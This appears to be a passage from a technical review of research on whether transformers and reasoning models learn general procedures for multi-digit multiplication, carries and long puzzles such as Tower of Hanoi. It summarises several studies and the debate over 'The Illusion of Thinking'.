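In multiplication, reversing the digits is not enough. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, number the digits from the right, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits of the two factors. Digit $c_k$ of the product then comes from

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

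where $r_k$ is the carry and $\hat c_k$ is the running sum for that column. For 48 × 39, the first running sum is 8 × 9 = 72, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 7. The next is 8 × 3 + 4 × 9 + 7 = 67, which gives 7 and a carry of 6. The last product, 4 × 3, brings the third to 18, and the answer is 1872.

The carry in addition can only be 0 or 1, so a written digit is enough to determine it. In a product of two four-digit numbers, a carry can be as large as 35, so the last digit written gives much less information about it. Each middle column also requires adding three or four products.

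Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with the digits of every number written in reverse order. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, even on its training examples, so it hadn't memorized them. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once, and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four middle digits. A network with 12 layers did no better.

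They trained a second network of the original size on examples that at first included the working. For 12 × 34, this would be 48 + 360, then the running total of 408, then the answer. After each pass through the examples, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got every test product right. Two layers are therefore enough to carry out the procedure, but ordinary training didn't find it, much as the graph network failed on chains it had the capacity to solve.

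### What the successful network stores

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer didn't respond properly to the lower input digits they depend on. In the successful network they did, and a probe could read the running sums much more accurately.

The successful network stores intermediate results at earlier positions. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at the current position. When the network later writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For $c_2$, these are the pairs multiplied in $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and the lower pairs that determine the carry.

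Bai and colleagues describe these stored values as partial products, but each head's output is really a weighted average of its two digits:

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. The average identifies the pair of digits, so later parts of the network presumably multiply them. The network also uses Fourier features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In its last layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The failed network showed no such pattern.

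This analysis suggested a way to train the network without any written working. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear readout to two heads in the second layer and penalized errors in the running sums it predicted:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } (\text{predicted } \hat c_k - \hat c_k)^2$$

The two-layer network then got 99% of products right. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and its attention heads paired digits in a similar way.

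This probably works because the extra loss rewards partial progress. A network that includes three of a column's four products has a running sum closer to the right one, so its squared error falls. But the last digit of an incomplete sum is little better than a guess, so the ordinary loss barely improves until the sum is nearly complete. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to this task. Someone has to know the right procedure already to supply the running sums.

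### A space before each digit

Spaces between digits can also make carries learnable without anyone labelling them. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (October 2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, and made sure that examples with many carries were common. The networks wrote the answer in the ordinary order and showed no working. With spaces, the best of three networks got 89% of products right, and the others got 80% and 78%. Without spaces, a network got 1%.

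A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces between digits, the network has to compute the next digit of the answer at a position that already holds one. A space holds no digit, so the network can devote its position to computing the next digit.

The network's states at these positions form a ring, arranged by the carry coming into the column. To test whether the network uses this, Satariyan and colleagues picked pairs of problems in which the products in one column had the same total, but the incoming carry was 5 in one problem and 10 in the other. They copied the state at the space before that column's digit from one problem to the other. Copying it late in the network changed the digit to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. For some of the other middle columns, the carry appeared first at the neighbouring column's space and only later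 moved to the column's own space. Most of the remaining errors were digits that were off by one, which a small error in the carry would explain.

A transformer can therefore represent carries explicitly even when it writes the hardest digits early. The researchers suggest that language models have bags of heuristics because their training data never required them to handle carries systematically. The evidence that spaces are the cause is less complete, because the researchers trained only one network without spaces and did not test whether the benefit comes from the free positions, the extra computation they allow, or easier alignment of columns. Deng and colleagues also put spaces between digits, but their models could only guess the middle digits of long products, so spaces aren't enough in every setup.

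### Multiplication on a grid

Wei argues that researchers have misdiagnosed why multiplication is difficult for neural networks. Long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits, and a dependency between distant digits appears only when the numbers are written in a line and the network must produce each digit of the answer in one step. Wei calls this dependency a "mirage" created by the layout and the type of network together.

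To show this, he puts two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains $a_i b_j$. At each step, values outside the first column move diagonally, one row down and one column to the left, until they reach the first column. There, each cell keeps the remainder when its value is divided by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes like this:

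| Step | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Row 0 is the lowest bit, so the result is 1001, or 9. No cell ever needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to predict the next state of the grid for numbers of 2 to 6 bits, then applied it repeatedly to larger grids. It got every test product right at every length up to 4,096 bits, although he tested only 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths. This is far beyond what scratchpads and position codes had achieved.

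However, the layout leaves the network much less to learn. The bits are multiplied and placed by column before the network starts, each cell has a signal showing whether its value is odd or even, and the training examples include the correct next grid. Rounding to whole numbers after each step also stops small errors from building up. The chain of carries remains, but the grid replaces a few long jumps with many short ones, so the network needs 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits.

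The layout isn't enough by itself either. Wei gave the same grids to five other networks, including transformers. All of them learned to predict single steps perfectly, then fell to 0% on larger grids when they had to apply their own steps repeatedly. He attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads its weight differently when there are more cells.

### Steps small enough for a lookup table

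Breaking a procedure into small enough steps means the network only has to learn a lookup table for each step, and the procedure as a whole can still be general.

Mohsenvand built a system called Sketchpad on this principle. It shows a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, three cells of a worksheet at a time. For addition, the cells hold the two digits of a column and the incoming carry. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and an ordinary program writes them down and moves on. Each number cell is blank or holds one of ten digits, and the carry is either present or absent, so addition has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. All the operations together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446.

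The model receives only the current view, so its behaviour can't depend on how long the problem is. Mohsenvand proved that such a system is correct at every length if and only if it is correct on every view the program can present. Before training, the model was correct on 12 of the 2,446 views. After training, it was correct on all of them, and the system solved all 220 problems in the test of long sums and products described earlier, three more than the best language model.

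No sample of long problems could provide this guarantee, but it covers only the model's part. Conventional code lays out the problem, moves the view and runs the outer loop of a division. The model has learned 2,446 small facts, and much of what makes them a general algorithm is in that code.

### Long procedures carried out in text

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, have no such program to move them from one step to the next. They have to choose the steps, keep track of where they are and carry out each step, all in one stream of text.

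Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the carrying out from the choosing. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The plan and all the necessary facts were in the prompt. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

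$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a test of single steps can therefore make it feasible to run a procedure ten times as long.

Real models did worse than this formula predicts. When they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, most had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being free of mistakes after 15 turns. Their accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record had no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Larger models had this problem too. The researchers suggest that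 a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

Reasoning models did not show this effect, and writing out their working let them complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without written working, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

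*LEAD* (2026) describes another way to keep old mistakes from spreading. The method repeatedly restarts the model with only the current state of a puzzle, so the model doesn't see its earlier working. This brings a reasoning model closer to Sketchpad, though a mistake in the state itself would still carry over.

A model can also choose the wrong procedure, for example by switching methods as problems get longer, as Gemini Pro may have done when adding numbers. A model can carry out every step correctly even though the procedure as a whole is a shortcut.

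### Reinforcement learning from easier problems

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check. It is unclear whether this produces methods that also work on harder problems. *POPE* and *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, described at the start, reported different results on whether easy problems help.

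Comparing reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts gives indirect evidence. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model puzzles of increasing size and let them use the same amount of text. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the largest. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped the reasoning models solve larger puzzles without giving them a method that worked at every size. But the comparison doesn't control which problems the models practised on, so it can't show how well a method learned from small problems works on larger ones.

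### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee and colleagues' results started an argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. The best-known puzzle in the study was Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, reliably solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero, typically at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below the length limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

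Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. He pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be together, have no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross with a boat for three. He also argued that models understand the puzzles but cut long lists of moves short. When he asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens, and the limit in the original experiments was 64,000.

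The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. The objection about length explains less, because they also note there that models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, long before reaching the length limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight disks.

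As for the program, it is a general algorithm, even if the model recalled it from the web. Writing it down shows that a model has the procedure available, but not that it can carry the procedure out for hundreds of moves. (*Communications of the ACM's A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which takes the sceptical side, concedes that many people also go wrong with eight disks.)

A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks the algorithm. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate produces a steep fall. These figures are calculations, not measurements:

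| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

*A model of errors in transformers* supports this explanation. In its tests, models received a simple rule for choosing each move and had to produce a growing number of moves with ten disks. The disks' labels were shuffled to rule out memorized solutions. Accuracy still collapsed, but it followed the curve that the paper predicts from small errors in attention building up over a long text.

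Accumulating errors can't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models' success depended partly on familiarity.

River Crossing also shows that the size of a puzzle can be a poor measure of its difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a single rule solves the puzzle at every size. That rule doesn't work with a boat for three, so solving 100 pairs with the larger boat is weak evidence that a model can solve five with the smaller one.

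Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Performance again dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%, and they conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. They had expected the performance of a model with a real algorithm to decline gradually as puzzles grew, but the table above shows that this test doesn't work for Tower of Hanoi. Their finding that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence that the models rely on heuristics.

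The strongest models can now carry out much longer procedures than those that started the dispute. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol got nearly all 1,000-digit sums right, and each of these has about as many dependent steps as Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Addition is more familiar and has simpler steps, so this doesn't show how the model would do on the puzzles, but about 100 steps is no longer a general limit on the procedures models can carry out in text.
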